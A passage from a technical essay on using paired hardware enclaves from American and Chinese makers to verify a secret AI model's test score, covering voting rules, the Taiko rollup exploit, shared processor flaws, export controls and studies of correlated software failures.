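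Those mixed committees were used to measure speed, and neither could have withstood a single flaw in TDX. The committee of four could tolerate one corrupt member but had two TDX members, and the committee of seven could tolerate two but had three. Intel makes both SGX and TDX, so it supplied three of the four members and five of the seven. In each case that is exactly 2t + 1, enough to rebuild every secret and approve any decision without Hygon. Hygon supplied only one member of the first committee and two of the second, too few to do either.

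A designer can prevent this by allowing each maker no more than t seats. Three makers would then fill only 3t of the 3t + 1 seats, so the committee needs at least four makers. The same limit applies to governments that can command their chipmakers. If Washington and Beijing divided all the seats between them, at least one would have more than t. They would need at least two more makers that neither of them controlled, and that did not answer to each other or to the same government.

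TeeDAO's members agree on the order of requests, hold shares and carry out one joint computation, so they don't compare two complete runs of the same program either. The prototype is good evidence that American and Chinese enclaves can check one another's attestations and work under a common rule, but it provides no evidence that they would give a large AI model the same score.

### Blockchains that ask for two proofs

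For some blockchain projects, as for the checkers on the Chinese side of the running example, the main danger is accepting a false result. A rollup is a secondary blockchain that processes transactions outside Ethereum, a major public blockchain, and reports the outcome to it. A program on Ethereum, called a contract, holds the users' deposits. If the contract accepts a false report, a thief can withdraw other people's money, so it requires proof that the rollup processed the transactions correctly.

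An enclave can supply the proof by processing the transactions and signing the outcome. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, which anyone can check without trusting the computer that produced it. Taiko is one such rollup, and its *Proving System* describes enclave proofs as generally faster and cheaper. Zero-knowledge proofs need far more computation but no trusted hardware.

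Phala's *Why Multi-Proof and What We Can Help* proposes running N enclaves and accepting a result if any one of them approves it. Results would still get through if every enclave but one failed, but an attacker who broke one enclave could approve a false result. Phala limits the damage by suggesting that the enclave be used in addition to a rollup's zero-knowledge proof. Automata's *TEE Prover* similarly uses an Intel SGX enclave as the second source of proof.

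Taiko requires two proofs and has four kinds available, two from SGX enclaves and two from zero-knowledge systems. The two SGX kinds come from independently written Ethereum programs, so a bug in one won't necessarily affect the other, but both rely on Intel. According to L2BEAT, which assesses the risks of rollups, Taiko's earlier rule accepted two SGX proofs without a zero-knowledge proof.

On 22 June 2026 a thief took about $1.7 million from Taiko. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) traces the theft to two mistakes. First, the private key Taiko used to sign its enclave programs was in a public code repository. That key identifies a program's publisher and is separate from the attestation key in the chip. Second, the contract that checked attestations ignored a flag showing whether an enclave was running in debug mode. Debug mode lets the machine's owner read and change the enclave's memory.

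The thief could therefore run Taiko's genuine program on a genuine Intel chip in debug mode. The measurement was correct, because the debug flag isn't part of it. The publisher's signature was also correct, and the certificates led back to Intel's root key. After the contract registered the enclave, the thief copied the enclave's signing key from its memory and used it to sign a proof of transactions that never happened.

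The attack did not require breaking Intel's hardware. BlockSec doesn't say which two proofs the thief submitted, but if both came from SGX, one faulty check would have been enough to defeat a rule that nominally required two proofs. The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit* (2026) reported that Taiko stopped the chain and urged users to withdraw their money. L2BEAT's *Taiko Alethia* records that Taiko then went seven and a half days without posting an update to Ethereum. Since 3 August, Taiko has required at least one of the two proofs to be a zero-knowledge proof, so it no longer accepts two from SGX.

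Any four of the five members of Taiko's Security Council can also override its rule by replacing the contracts immediately, without a vote by the holders of Taiko's currency. L2BEAT notes that the Taiko team appointed the members, who include the company itself and a co-founder. This power helps in an emergency, but anyone who controlled four seats could get a false result accepted without forging a proof.

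Base, another rollup, uses a waiting period where Taiko requires a second proof. Under Base's Azul design, specified in *Proof System*, a result backed by only an Amazon Nitro enclave or only a zero-knowledge proof becomes final after seven days. If both back the same result, the wait falls to one day. Normally, only the enclave submits a proof. During the wait, anyone can recompute the result and use a zero-knowledge proof to overturn it, and a successful challenger receives the original prover's deposit.

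Base's design therefore accepts the enclave's proof provisionally, for convenience, and lets a mathematical proof override it. This works because Base's transactions are public, so any outsider can check them for errors. An outsider couldn't recheck the American company's test, because the weights and the questions are secret.

None of these four projects requires enclaves from two different makers to agree. Phala would accept any one enclave, while Automata, Taiko and Base combine one maker's enclaves with another kind of proof. A US-Chinese pair would replace the zero-knowledge proof with a second piece of hardware that could itself be corrupt. A zero-knowledge proof would be better in principle, since neither government could forge it by giving orders to a chipmaker. But these proofs take a lot of computation even for financial transactions, and running 1,000 questions through a large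 model involves far more arithmetic.

### What carries over to the AI test

The American company and its Chinese checkers have little choice of voting rule. If one enclave were enough, the American maker could certify a pass and the Chinese maker a fail, and both certificates would be valid. With only two blocs, a committee like TeeDAO's would give one of them too many seats. The remaining option is a two-of-two rule, which requires both enclaves to agree, but either side could then block a result.

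The two sides could still weaken that rule by accident when they decide how to treat a mismatch. If a mismatch counts as a fail, the Chinese maker can fail any model by itself by having its enclave give a false answer. If it counts as a pass, the American maker can pass any model the same way. A mismatch has to count as no verdict, so that a model passes or fails only when both enclaves agree.

Splitting the weights between the enclaves would address the main objection to the pair, that the secret model has to enter a rival's machine. But it would leave no separate results to compare, because an enclave with only a share of the weights can't do the whole calculation. The enclaves would have to carry out one joint calculation, and confidence in the score would then depend on the cryptographic protocol that detects cheating between them.

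Storing the shares would be manageable. Xu and colleagues' secrets were about one kilobyte each, so at the speed of their mixed committee of four, loading a terabyte of weights would take about 11 hours. Computing with the shares would be harder. Enclaves can add shares without communicating, but each multiplication takes several rounds of messages, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for every word it generates. Engineers can group many multiplications into one exchange, but each layer of the model has to wait for the one before it, so the delays add up. TeeDAO's method also needs an honest majority, which two parties that distrust each other can't provide, so they would need a different protocol that generally needs more computation and communication.

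Small secrets, such as signing keys, are much easier to split. The two enclaves could share the key that signs the final verdict, so that neither could issue a valid verdict without the other. A third state would then have only one signature to check, though the shared key would not protect the weights. TeeDAO's prototype includes joint signatures of this type, and Connell and colleagues cite an earlier system, Myst, that splits trust for signing and decryption across many hardware devices.

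Refreshing doesn't help protect the weights either, because it makes a stolen share useless but has no effect on a complete copy. Eviction is more useful, because the two sides could remove a flawed type of enclave before the next test. They would need evidence from independent researchers as well as from the chipmakers, because a chipmaker might hide some of it.

Taiko's loss is also relevant to how each side should check the other's attestation. BlockSec recommends that the checker reject enclaves in debug mode and verify the measurement, the publisher's identity, the product number and the security version. China's engineers should run these checks on the American enclave and the company's engineers should run them on the Chinese one, each using their own software. If both used the same program, a single missing check could let a bad enclave through on both sides.

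Someone also has to be able to change the system, if only to repair it. Signal can do this through its app and Taiko through its council. If either state could change the agreed test program or the list of acceptable firmware alone, it could bypass the two-of-two rule without tampering with an enclave, so both would have to approve every change. Each state could then obstruct testing in another way, by refusing approval. If researchers found a flaw in the American enclave, for example, China could refuse to approve the repaired version, and testing would stop until China approved it.

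## Choosing two enclaves that do not share weaknesses

Like TeeDAO, a two-of-two rule depends on attackers needing a separate exploit for each type of enclave. Hygon's processors began as an AMD design, so that assumption is weakest for AMD and Hygon, which look like the obvious American-Chinese pair.

### The candidates

The main processors available use three instruction sets, the basic commands a processor can execute. Intel, AMD and Hygon use x86, Huawei uses Arm, and several Chinese research groups use RISC-V, an open standard that anyone can build on.

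| Enclave | Instruction set | What it protects | Who holds the root key | AI accelerator | Published scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | x86 | A virtual machine | Intel | With NVIDIA's GPUs | Design analysis and several attacks |
| AMD SEV-SNP | x86 | A virtual machine | AMD | With NVIDIA's GPUs | Formal verification and many attacks |
| AWS Nitro | x86 or Arm | A virtual machine in Amazon's cloud | Amazon | No | Some surveys leave it out |
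| NVIDIA confidential computing | NVIDIA's own | A GPU joined to a confidential virtual machine | NVIDIA | Yes | Limited, as the design is closed |
| Hygon CSV3 | x86 | A virtual machine | Hygon | Devices can connect; protection unclear | Almost none |
| Huawei Kunpeng with virtCCA | Arm | A virtual machine | Huawei | Unclear | Little |
| Huawei Ascend-CC (prototype) | Arm control cores, Huawei's own AI cores | A whole accelerator card | Huawei | Yes | Its designers' own evaluation |
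| Penglai (research design) | RISC-V | A program | Whoever makes the chip | Only in a research extension | Academic papers |

Because NVIDIA's GPUs depend on a confidential virtual machine, an American enclave for a large model would pair an NVIDIA GPU with an Intel or AMD processor. Amazon's Nitro is a poor fit for a US-Chinese test because Amazon designs the isolation, signs the attestations and owns the building, so China's checkers would have no machine to guard. Li and colleagues left Nitro out of their survey because Amazon implements it entirely in software.

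AMD's enclave has received the most formal verification work. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) aims to verify SEV. A large model would depend on traffic between the virtual machine and attached devices, but the paper's scope excludes SEV-TIO, the extension that protects this traffic.

Hygon's is the Chinese enclave that researchers have run alongside American ones. OpenAnolis' *Hygon*, a list of fixes to a Chinese version of Linux, includes one for passing devices through to a CSV3 virtual machine, so an accelerator can probably be connected. The fix doesn't show that the traffic is encrypted or that the accelerator can attest to its own state.

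Huawei's Kunpeng server processors offer confidential virtual machines under the name virtCCA, which builds on Arm's older TrustZone technology. Li and colleagues also exclude TrustZone, because it gives a remote user no way to check what an enclave contained when it started. In virtCCA, that check, called attestation, has to come from whatever Huawei has added to TrustZone.

Huawei's accelerator enclave is more interesting for this purpose. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, treat the entire host computer as hostile, including its main processor. Their enclave, a project of Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, is the accelerator card alone, and it works like this:

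1. The card starts up, measures its firmware and checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. A security module on the chip derives keys, and the card sets up encrypted channels with the owner of the model and the owner of the data.
3. Both owners send their material in encrypted form.
4. The card cuts the host's access to the memory it is about to use, and only then decrypts the model and the data.
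5. It checks the list of operations that the host has asked it to perform. Otherwise a dishonest host could slip in an instruction to copy the weights out.
6. It runs the model, encrypts the results, and gives the host access to them.

Huawei's card doesn't require the model's owner and the data's owner to trust each other, which suits the American company and its Chinese verifiers. According to Dhar and colleagues' comparison of accelerator enclaves, NVIDIA's system doesn't support that arrangement. But both owners still have to trust Huawei, so the card could serve only as the Chinese half of a pair.

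The prototype ran on an Ascend 910A with 32 gigabytes of memory. It slowed one eight-billion-parameter language model by 0.028 per cent and needed new firmware but no new hardware. A 13-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on inputs longer than about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a 70-billion-parameter model would not fit on the card. A leading model would need many cards and protected links between them. Dhar and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks from their threat model.

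Outsiders can read Penglai's design, which is an advantage. But Li and colleagues class it as an academic prototype, and its use for AI is even less developed. A system called sNPU extends Penglai to an accelerator on the same chip. According to Dhar and colleagues' comparison, sNPU's accelerator has a hardware root of trust and a secure startup but no remote attestation, so neither government could check from outside what it had run.

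### What Hygon took from AMD

Hygon started as a joint venture between AMD and a Chinese company, Haiguang. Tom's Hardware's *Hygon Dhyana SoC Supported in Linux Kernel 5.20* says the partners formed it soon after the US banned sales of Intel's Xeon server processors to China. AMD said it let the venture build its own variations on Zen, AMD's processor architecture, rather than selling it finished designs.

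In 2018, Hygon's engineers asked the Linux maintainers to support the company's first processor, Dhyana. They wrote in *Add support for Hygon's Dhyana Family 18h processor*, a letter to the Linux kernel mailing list, that Dhyana "originates from AMD technology" and shares most of its architecture with AMD's family 17h, which includes the first Zen chips. Dhyana had a new manufacturer's name and new identification numbers, but Linux reused most of AMD's support code for it.

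The enclave has the same origin. A Hygon developer who posts as wojiaohanliyang (2024), in *2nd patchset for CSV3*, describes its three generations:

| Processor | Enclave | What it added | Relation to AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon 2 | CSV1 | Encrypted memory, with a separate key for each virtual machine | Interface compatible with SEV |
| Hygon 3 | CSV2 | Encrypted processor state | Interface compatible with SEV-ES |
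| Hygon 5 | CSV3 | Hardware that keeps the host out of the virtual machine's memory | No compatibility claimed |

Software can detect the first generation the same way on AMD and Hygon chips, by reading bit 1 of the processor's feature flags in block 0x8000001f. That bit indicates SEV on an AMD chip, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, and CSV on a Hygon chip, according to Jiang's *Documentation/arch/x86*.

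Hygon made at least two substantial changes, one of which was to encrypt memory with SM4, a Chinese national cipher. This would protect a Hygon machine from a mistake in AMD's encryption circuit, but it wouldn't necessarily help against an attack that exploits how the processor uses the cipher.

CSV3 departs further from AMD's design. AMD's SEV-SNP and Hygon's CSV3 are both meant to stop the host from tampering with a virtual machine's memory. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), which compares Intel's enclave with AMD's, explains that SEV-SNP relies on a reverse mapping table, a record of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. CSV3 uses dedicated isolation hardware instead. As Jiang describes it, the host reserves a block of memory and hands it to a secure processor, a separate unit inside the Hygon chip. The secure processor assigns the memory to a virtual machine, and the isolation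 hardware blocks all other access. Only the secure processor can change those settings. To share a page with the host, the virtual machine must send the secure processor a request to release it.

That leaves the secure processor, which manages the keys in both designs. AMD's is a small 32-bit Arm Cortex-A5. Jiang doesn't say which processor Hygon uses, or how much of its firmware came from AMD. OpenAnolis documents behaviour that differs between builds of Hygon's firmware, which suggests that Hygon maintains its own version, though it may have kept much of AMD's code.

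Newer Hygon chips still resemble AMD's. *Add support for Hygon Family 18h model 4h~8h processors* (Fu, 2026) describes a new arrangement of cores and a new way to load microcode, the low-level instructions a maker can update after sale. One of the patches removes a workaround that Linux had applied to Hygon chips. But Fu makes several of the changes in files that Linux keeps for AMD.

A designer therefore has to specify the generation. Xu and colleagues ran TeeDAO on a Hygon C86-3G 7390. If "3G" means third generation, that machine had CSV2, which lacks the isolation hardware and is much closer to AMD's older enclave. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether CSV2 shared SEV-ES's fault in measuring its startup code. *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest* (December 2024) stated that one current Chinese version of Linux still could not request a CSV3 attestation. TeeDAO's results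 therefore probably come from CSV2, the Hygon enclave least suited to this design.

Because the Hygon chip descends from an AMD design, each government also has an advantage against the other's machine. Washington could ask AMD's engineers where the original design was weakest, and Beijing could ask Hygon's engineers the same about AMD's chips.

### Parts that other pairs share

Choosing Intel instead of AMD avoids the shared ancestry, but Intel still buys standard parts and runs common software.

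AMD's secure processor uses an Arm Cortex-A5, and Huawei's Ascend card also contains Arm cores, one of which runs the firmware. These are different models, and a flaw in one may well be absent from the other. Still, pairing AMD with Huawei would mean relying on a common supplier at the point where each machine establishes trust.

Foundries, the factories that make chips, are harder to trace. TSMC makes leading chips for AMD and NVIDIA, and it made early Ascend 910 chips for Huawei until US rules stopped it in 2020. Intel makes its own TDX server processors. There is little public information about who makes Hygon's recent chips. A shared foundry seems a smaller risk than a shared design, because a corrupt foundry would have to alter two unrelated designs to compromise both enclaves.

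The operating system is a more practical concern. Linux will probably run on both hosts, but the hosts are outside the protected area, so a bug there should let an attacker stop the test but not change the score. A bug in the Linux kernel inside each virtual machine is more serious, because an attacker who controls that kernel can change the program or read its data. The Ascend card also boots a minimal Linux kernel, inside the part that users must trust. Gloria Z recommends removing everything the job doesn't need from the kernel, and says that having no kernel would be ideal. The GPU driver makes that impossible for AI jobs.

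Two Chinese machines might not have separate software either. Huawei engineers reviewed the CSV3 code that Hygon contributed to openEuler, another Chinese version of Linux.

It is harder to decide whether both enclaves should use the same compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program. Gloria Z recommends reproducible builds, in which anyone using the same source code and tools gets an identical program. Both governments could then confirm what they were about to run, but a fault in the agreed compiler would affect both enclaves. AMD, Intel and Hygon machines could run the same program file, while a Huawei machine would need its own. Using two compilers would reduce the shared risk but require checking two builds.

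The two enclaves can also end up sharing attestation software. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, describes a system that adds a second security chip, a TPM, to a confidential server. The TPM signs a report on what started inside the virtual machine, and a certificate authority independent of the processor's maker certifies the TPM. The system already runs in production on Hygon CSV, and AMD and Intel versions are in development. A neutral state could run that authority, which would give it an independent signature on each machine. But the TPM could not reveal a weakness inside the processor, and if both sides installed the same software, one bug might lead both to accept a false report.

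Open designs for roots of trust raise the same difficulty. Gloria Z observes that security parts used by parties who distrust each other tend to become public goods. That would make the parts easier to inspect, but it would also put the same part, with any flaws it has, in both enclaves.

### Flaws that crossed from one maker to another

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and running them early. The Spectre family of flaws lets attackers learn secrets from the traces this leaves. Nearly every fast processor works this way, so chips from different makers have related flaws.

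The Linux kernel documentation lists Intel, AMD and Hygon processors as affected by VMSCAPE, a recent speculative-execution flaw. Another page, *Cross-Thread Return Address Predictions*, lists AMD family 17h and Hygon family 18h as affected by a second flaw. Pu's *x86/srso*, a 2023 patch from Hygon, adds a third to Linux's list of flaws in Hygon chips, which already included a fourth.

| Flaw | Products affected | Response |
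|---|---|---|
| VMSCAPE | Several Intel generations, AMD Zen, Hygon family 18h | Linux added a protection |
| Cross-thread return address predictions | AMD family 17h, Hygon family 18h | Linux flags both makes |
| Retbleed | AMD families 15h to 17h, Hygon family 18h | Linux flags both makes |
| Inception (SRSO) | AMD Zen, Hygon family 18h | Linux protected AMD first, Hygon weeks later |
| StackWarp | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | AMD issued microcode patches; a notice says Hygon is immune |
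| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Both makers called physical attacks out of scope |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Intel called physical attacks out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Both makers called physical attacks out of scope |

In August 2023, researchers disclosed Inception, a flaw in AMD's processors that Hygon's chips had inherited. The following month, Pu sent a correction that added one word to the Linux list, switching on for Hygon the protection that AMD's engineers had already written. Phoronix's *Linux Now Mitigating Hygon CPUs For Inception/SRSO Vulnerability* found the delay surprising, since people had assumed from the start that Hygon was affected. During those weeks, the flaw was public, but the main version of Linux did not yet protect Hygon's chips against it. Two governments that used a Hygon enclave would be wise to suspend it whenever AMD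 announced a flaw, until someone had shown that Hygon's chips were safe.

StackWarp may be an exception. CISPA, the German research centre whose staff found it, says that it affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and defeats protections in SEV-SNP virtual machines. The Chinese server maker H3C hosts a notice, *海光处理器免疫 StackWarp 漏洞的说明*, whose title says that Hygon processors are immune. If they are, Hygon has changed or disabled something that AMD kept through five generations. An independent test would be far more convincing than a supplier's notice and could help show how much the two designs now differ.

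The last three flaws in the table, all published in autumn 2025, are attacks on the connection between processor and memory. Intel and AMD design their processors separately, but Battering RAM and TEE.fail each affected both makers because both use memory outside the chip. The makers' response is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's physical security, but the host of a US-Chinese test may be the attacker. Gloria Z calls extracting keys in this general way "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty setting.

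The published demonstrations used American machines. Hygon's isolation hardware blocks forbidden requests inside the processor, and nothing in Jiang's description suggests that it would detect equipment attached outside. Until someone tests a Hygon server, a designer should assume that it is exposed as well.

### Has anyone tested the Chinese enclaves?

Xu and colleagues' timeline of representative attacks on enclaves lists ten, all against Intel or AMD products and none against Hygon's CSV. This does not show that CSV is stronger, because university researchers with easy access to the hardware and to English documentation have been attacking Intel and AMD products for more than a decade.

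Outside researchers have found flaws in Chinese processors. Michely (2024), in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*, reports that CISPA researchers found a flaw in the C910, a processor from Alibaba's chip company T-Head, which gives an attacker complete access to the memory. The only remedy is to disable the chip's vector extension, which speeds up the kind of arithmetic AI uses. The researchers also found flaws in two other T-Head models. Open designs have problems too. NVD's *CVE-2025-63094 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of vulnerabilities, records a Spectre-type weakness in two versions of XiangShan, an open Chinese RISC-V processor.

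Chinese researchers also test processors. *A Survey of Processor Hardware Vulnerability*, published in a Chinese journal, reports experiments with representative flaws on chips from several makers. Like CISPA's work, it concerns processors in general. As far as public sources show, nobody outside the makers has published an attack on CSV3's isolation hardware or on Ascend-CC, or an audit of either.

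The Chinese government may have tested both in private, which would satisfy Beijing about its own enclave. Private tests would not reassure the American company, because an enclave it has not seen tested might leak its weights to third parties as well as to Beijing. Each side could give the other's researchers a few production machines and a year to break them, and publish the results. This would cost little compared with the rest of the scheme.

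### Scoring a pair

There is no standard way to measure how much two enclaves have in common. The procedure below is a suggestion, and its scores are judgements based on the evidence above.

1. Specify the exact processor, enclave generation and firmware on each side.
2. List the layers whose failure could produce a false verdict or expose the weights.
3. Score each layer 0 if the two sides have no known common origin, 1 if they share a technique, a standard or a heavily modified ancestor, and 2 if they share a supplier, design or body of code.
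4. If a published flaw affects both sides at some layer, raise a score of 0 to 1.
5. If nothing public settles the matter, score it 2. Add a question mark wherever outsiders have not tested the claim.

| Layer | AMD SEV-SNP and Hygon CSV3 | Intel TDX and Hygon CSV3 | Intel TDX and Huawei Ascend-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker and root key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Processor cores | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Enclave design | 1? | 0? | 0? |
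| Security firmware | 2? | 0? | 0? |
| Memory outside the processor | 2 | 2 | 1? |
| Kernel inside the enclave | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Test program and compiler | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Foundry | 2? | 0 | 0 |

One shared flaw can be enough to open both machines, so adding up the columns would be misleading. It's better to check whether each 2 in the table can be removed. The designer of an Intel-Hygon pair could use a different kernel and compiler on each side. Guards and sealed rooms can reduce the risk to memory. But a buyer can't remove AMD's design from a Hygon processor, so AMD with Hygon ranks last.

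Intel and Huawei have the least in common. The Ascend card keeps the decrypted model out of the host's main memory, so the 2025 attacks on the connection to that memory shouldn't carry over directly, though nobody has published a test. The column for this pair is also based on a prototype that only its designers have evaluated. Intel and Hygon's CSV3 share more, but both are commercial products, and together they look like the better choice today for a small model that runs on ordinary processors. A large model needs accelerators, so the stronger candidate is Intel and NVIDIA paired with Ascend, provided that outsiders test the Ascend enclave first. The scoring would then need another column for NVIDIA's GPUs, which run the same PyTorch software as Ascend but do their arithmetic differently.

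### Which pairs can lawfully share a room

Export controls could exclude a pair that scores well. The US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019 and Hygon a month later. The list restricts what American companies may send to those firms, including technology. An American company could perhaps buy a Hygon server without a licence, but it might need one to help Hygon's engineers adapt the server for the test.

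Huawei's accelerators are more difficult to use. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using recent Ascend chips without authorisation might break US export rules, since Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The warning would apply to the American company in the running example as soon as its model ran on one. The US has also required licences to export NVIDIA's most advanced chips to China since 2022, and has changed which chips are covered several times. Chinese procurement guidelines from late 2023 steer government offices away from Intel and AMD processors.

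The location therefore affects which rules apply. In Virginia, the NVIDIA chips would need no export licence, but the Chinese machine would fall under American rules. In Beijing, the NVIDIA chips would need permission. Hosting the machines in a neutral country might require consent from both Washington and Beijing, since American export rules still apply to American chips abroad.

Two governments that had agreed to run the test could issue the licences themselves. The rules are a bigger obstacle for the universities and companies that would have to try the idea first. Intel with Hygon is probably the easiest pair for them, since Xu and colleagues have already run both makers' machines on one local network. A first trial could use a model with public weights, so that no secret model has to be sent to a Chinese machine.

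## Estimating how likely both enclaves are to fail together

A list of shared parts shows where one flaw could compromise both enclaves, but not how likely that is. The earlier figure of 0.01 for a false verdict is based on the assumption that the enclaves fail independently. Nobody has failure data for pairs of enclaves. The nearest evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers have argued for decades about whether separately written programs fail independently.

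In N-version design, several teams build the same system from one specification without talking to each other, and comparing the outputs catches mistakes that only one team made. Hardware engineers had long relied on spare parts, since two identical parts rarely wear out at the same time. Eckhardt and colleagues note in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that this reasoning doesn't automatically apply to software. Programs fail because of design mistakes, so a second copy fails on the same input as the first. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed writing the second version separately, because they conjectured that independent teams would seldom make the same mistake.

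Early trials could not establish how likely different versions of a program were to fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that researchers in two of these trials counted an output as correct whenever the versions agreed, so they would have missed any mistake that the versions shared.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

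Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test independence directly. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it, and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. The Virginia students wrote nine programs and the Irvine students wrote eighteen. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

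They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Each program had to produce 241 values per input, and the researchers counted a failure if any value differed from the output of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have been expected to fail on the same input about 127 times if their failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The result was about 100 standard deviations from the one expected under independence.

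A two-of-two rule depends on pairs, and the published counts are detailed enough to work out how an average pair would have done:

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Both programs in a pair, on average | 13 |
| Both programs in a pair, if failures were independent | 0.36 |

An average pair of programs failed together 36 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, but only about 1/54 as often as a single program failed.

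Pairs varied widely around the average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, written on the other side of the country, failed on all of them. Using both would have been no safer than using program 8 alone. But 126 of the 162 pairs with one program from each university never failed together. In 72 of those 126, at least one program never failed at all. Someone who commissioned two programs could not have known beforehand which kind of pair they would get.

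Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. One shared fault concerned the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four other students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results in borderline cases because of rounding.

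Both mistakes came from students misunderstanding geometry or computer arithmetic in the same way, not from the specification. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

### Avizienis's objections

Avizienis and his former students criticised the experiment for years. They mainly complained that it had tested casual student programming instead of N-version design, which they regarded as a strict development process. Avizienis conjectured that his process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. As evidence he cited a later UCLA experiment, in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. Testers found 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of faults was identical.

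Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because two programs can contain different mistakes, in unrelated parts of the code, and still fail on the same difficult input. The UCLA team had not published the failure rates needed to test for this. Its specification was 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, so Knight and Leveson thought the six programs had practically the same design.

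The critics also considered 200 acceptance tests too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs and that the acceptance test was only an entry requirement for the experiment. They cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures. A plausible reason is that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

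Knight and Leveson's comparison of the published experiments gives these results:

| Experiment | Programs | Inputs | Failure rate of one program | Failure rate of three programs voting | Did failures look independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 7 | 32 | Not reported | 0.10 | Not tested |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | No |
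| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | No |
| UCLA, six languages | 6 | 1,000 | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |

The NASA result is the strongest evidence against the complaint about casual programming. Four universities took part, using a method close to UCLA's, and the analysts, who included one of Avizienis's former students, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting still made failures about 30 times rarer in the NASA experiment and about 17 times rarer in Knight and Leveson's. It hardly helped in Kelly's, though he may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs.

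Mark Joseph, another of the critics, raised an objection that is more relevant to the AI test than it was to missiles. He argued that a set of versions gives a wrong answer only if the versions make similar errors, because two different wrong answers would merely disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has also failed, and for an aircraft in flight that is usually right. In the American company's test, though, a mismatch means no verdict, which is much less harmful than a false pass. But this protection is lost if the enclaves compare only "pass" or "fail", because any two wrong answers will then match.

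Knight and Leveson mention two working systems that treat a disagreement this way. The Airbus A310 used two programs, on different microprocessors, to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if they disagreed. Both systems had a safe state to fall back on, but they could not have detected a mistake that their two programs shared.

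### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically how programs written in complete isolation could fail together. They supposed that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, taken over all the programs that competent teams might have written. A single program then fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

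P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the prediction under independence. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. So two programs written without contact will still fail together more often than independence predicts, because they tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

Suppose that a program fails on a hard input with probability 0.55 and on an easy one with probability 0.05, and that one input in ten is hard. Its overall failure probability is

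0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1

Two such programs fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325

which is more than three times the 0.01 that independence would give.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Inputs that are hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method has its own difficulty function:

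P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. In the example, suppose that method B is equally reliable overall but has trouble with a different tenth of the inputs. One program of each kind will then fail together with probability

0.1 × (0.55 × 0.05) + 0.1 × (0.05 × 0.55) + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.0075

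which is lower than under independence.

This is possible in theory, but a designer shouldn't count on it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later extension of both models, says the covariance is probably not negative in practice. It adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case, so using different methods should not raise the chance of joint failure and may reduce it.

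For enclaves, an "input" can be an attack or a physical disturbance. The 2025 memory attacks were hard inputs because they worked on both Intel and AMD products. A second maker therefore adds less assurance if it protects external memory in the same way than if it uses a different method, as Huawei's accelerator card does.

### Backups that failed and versions that agreed

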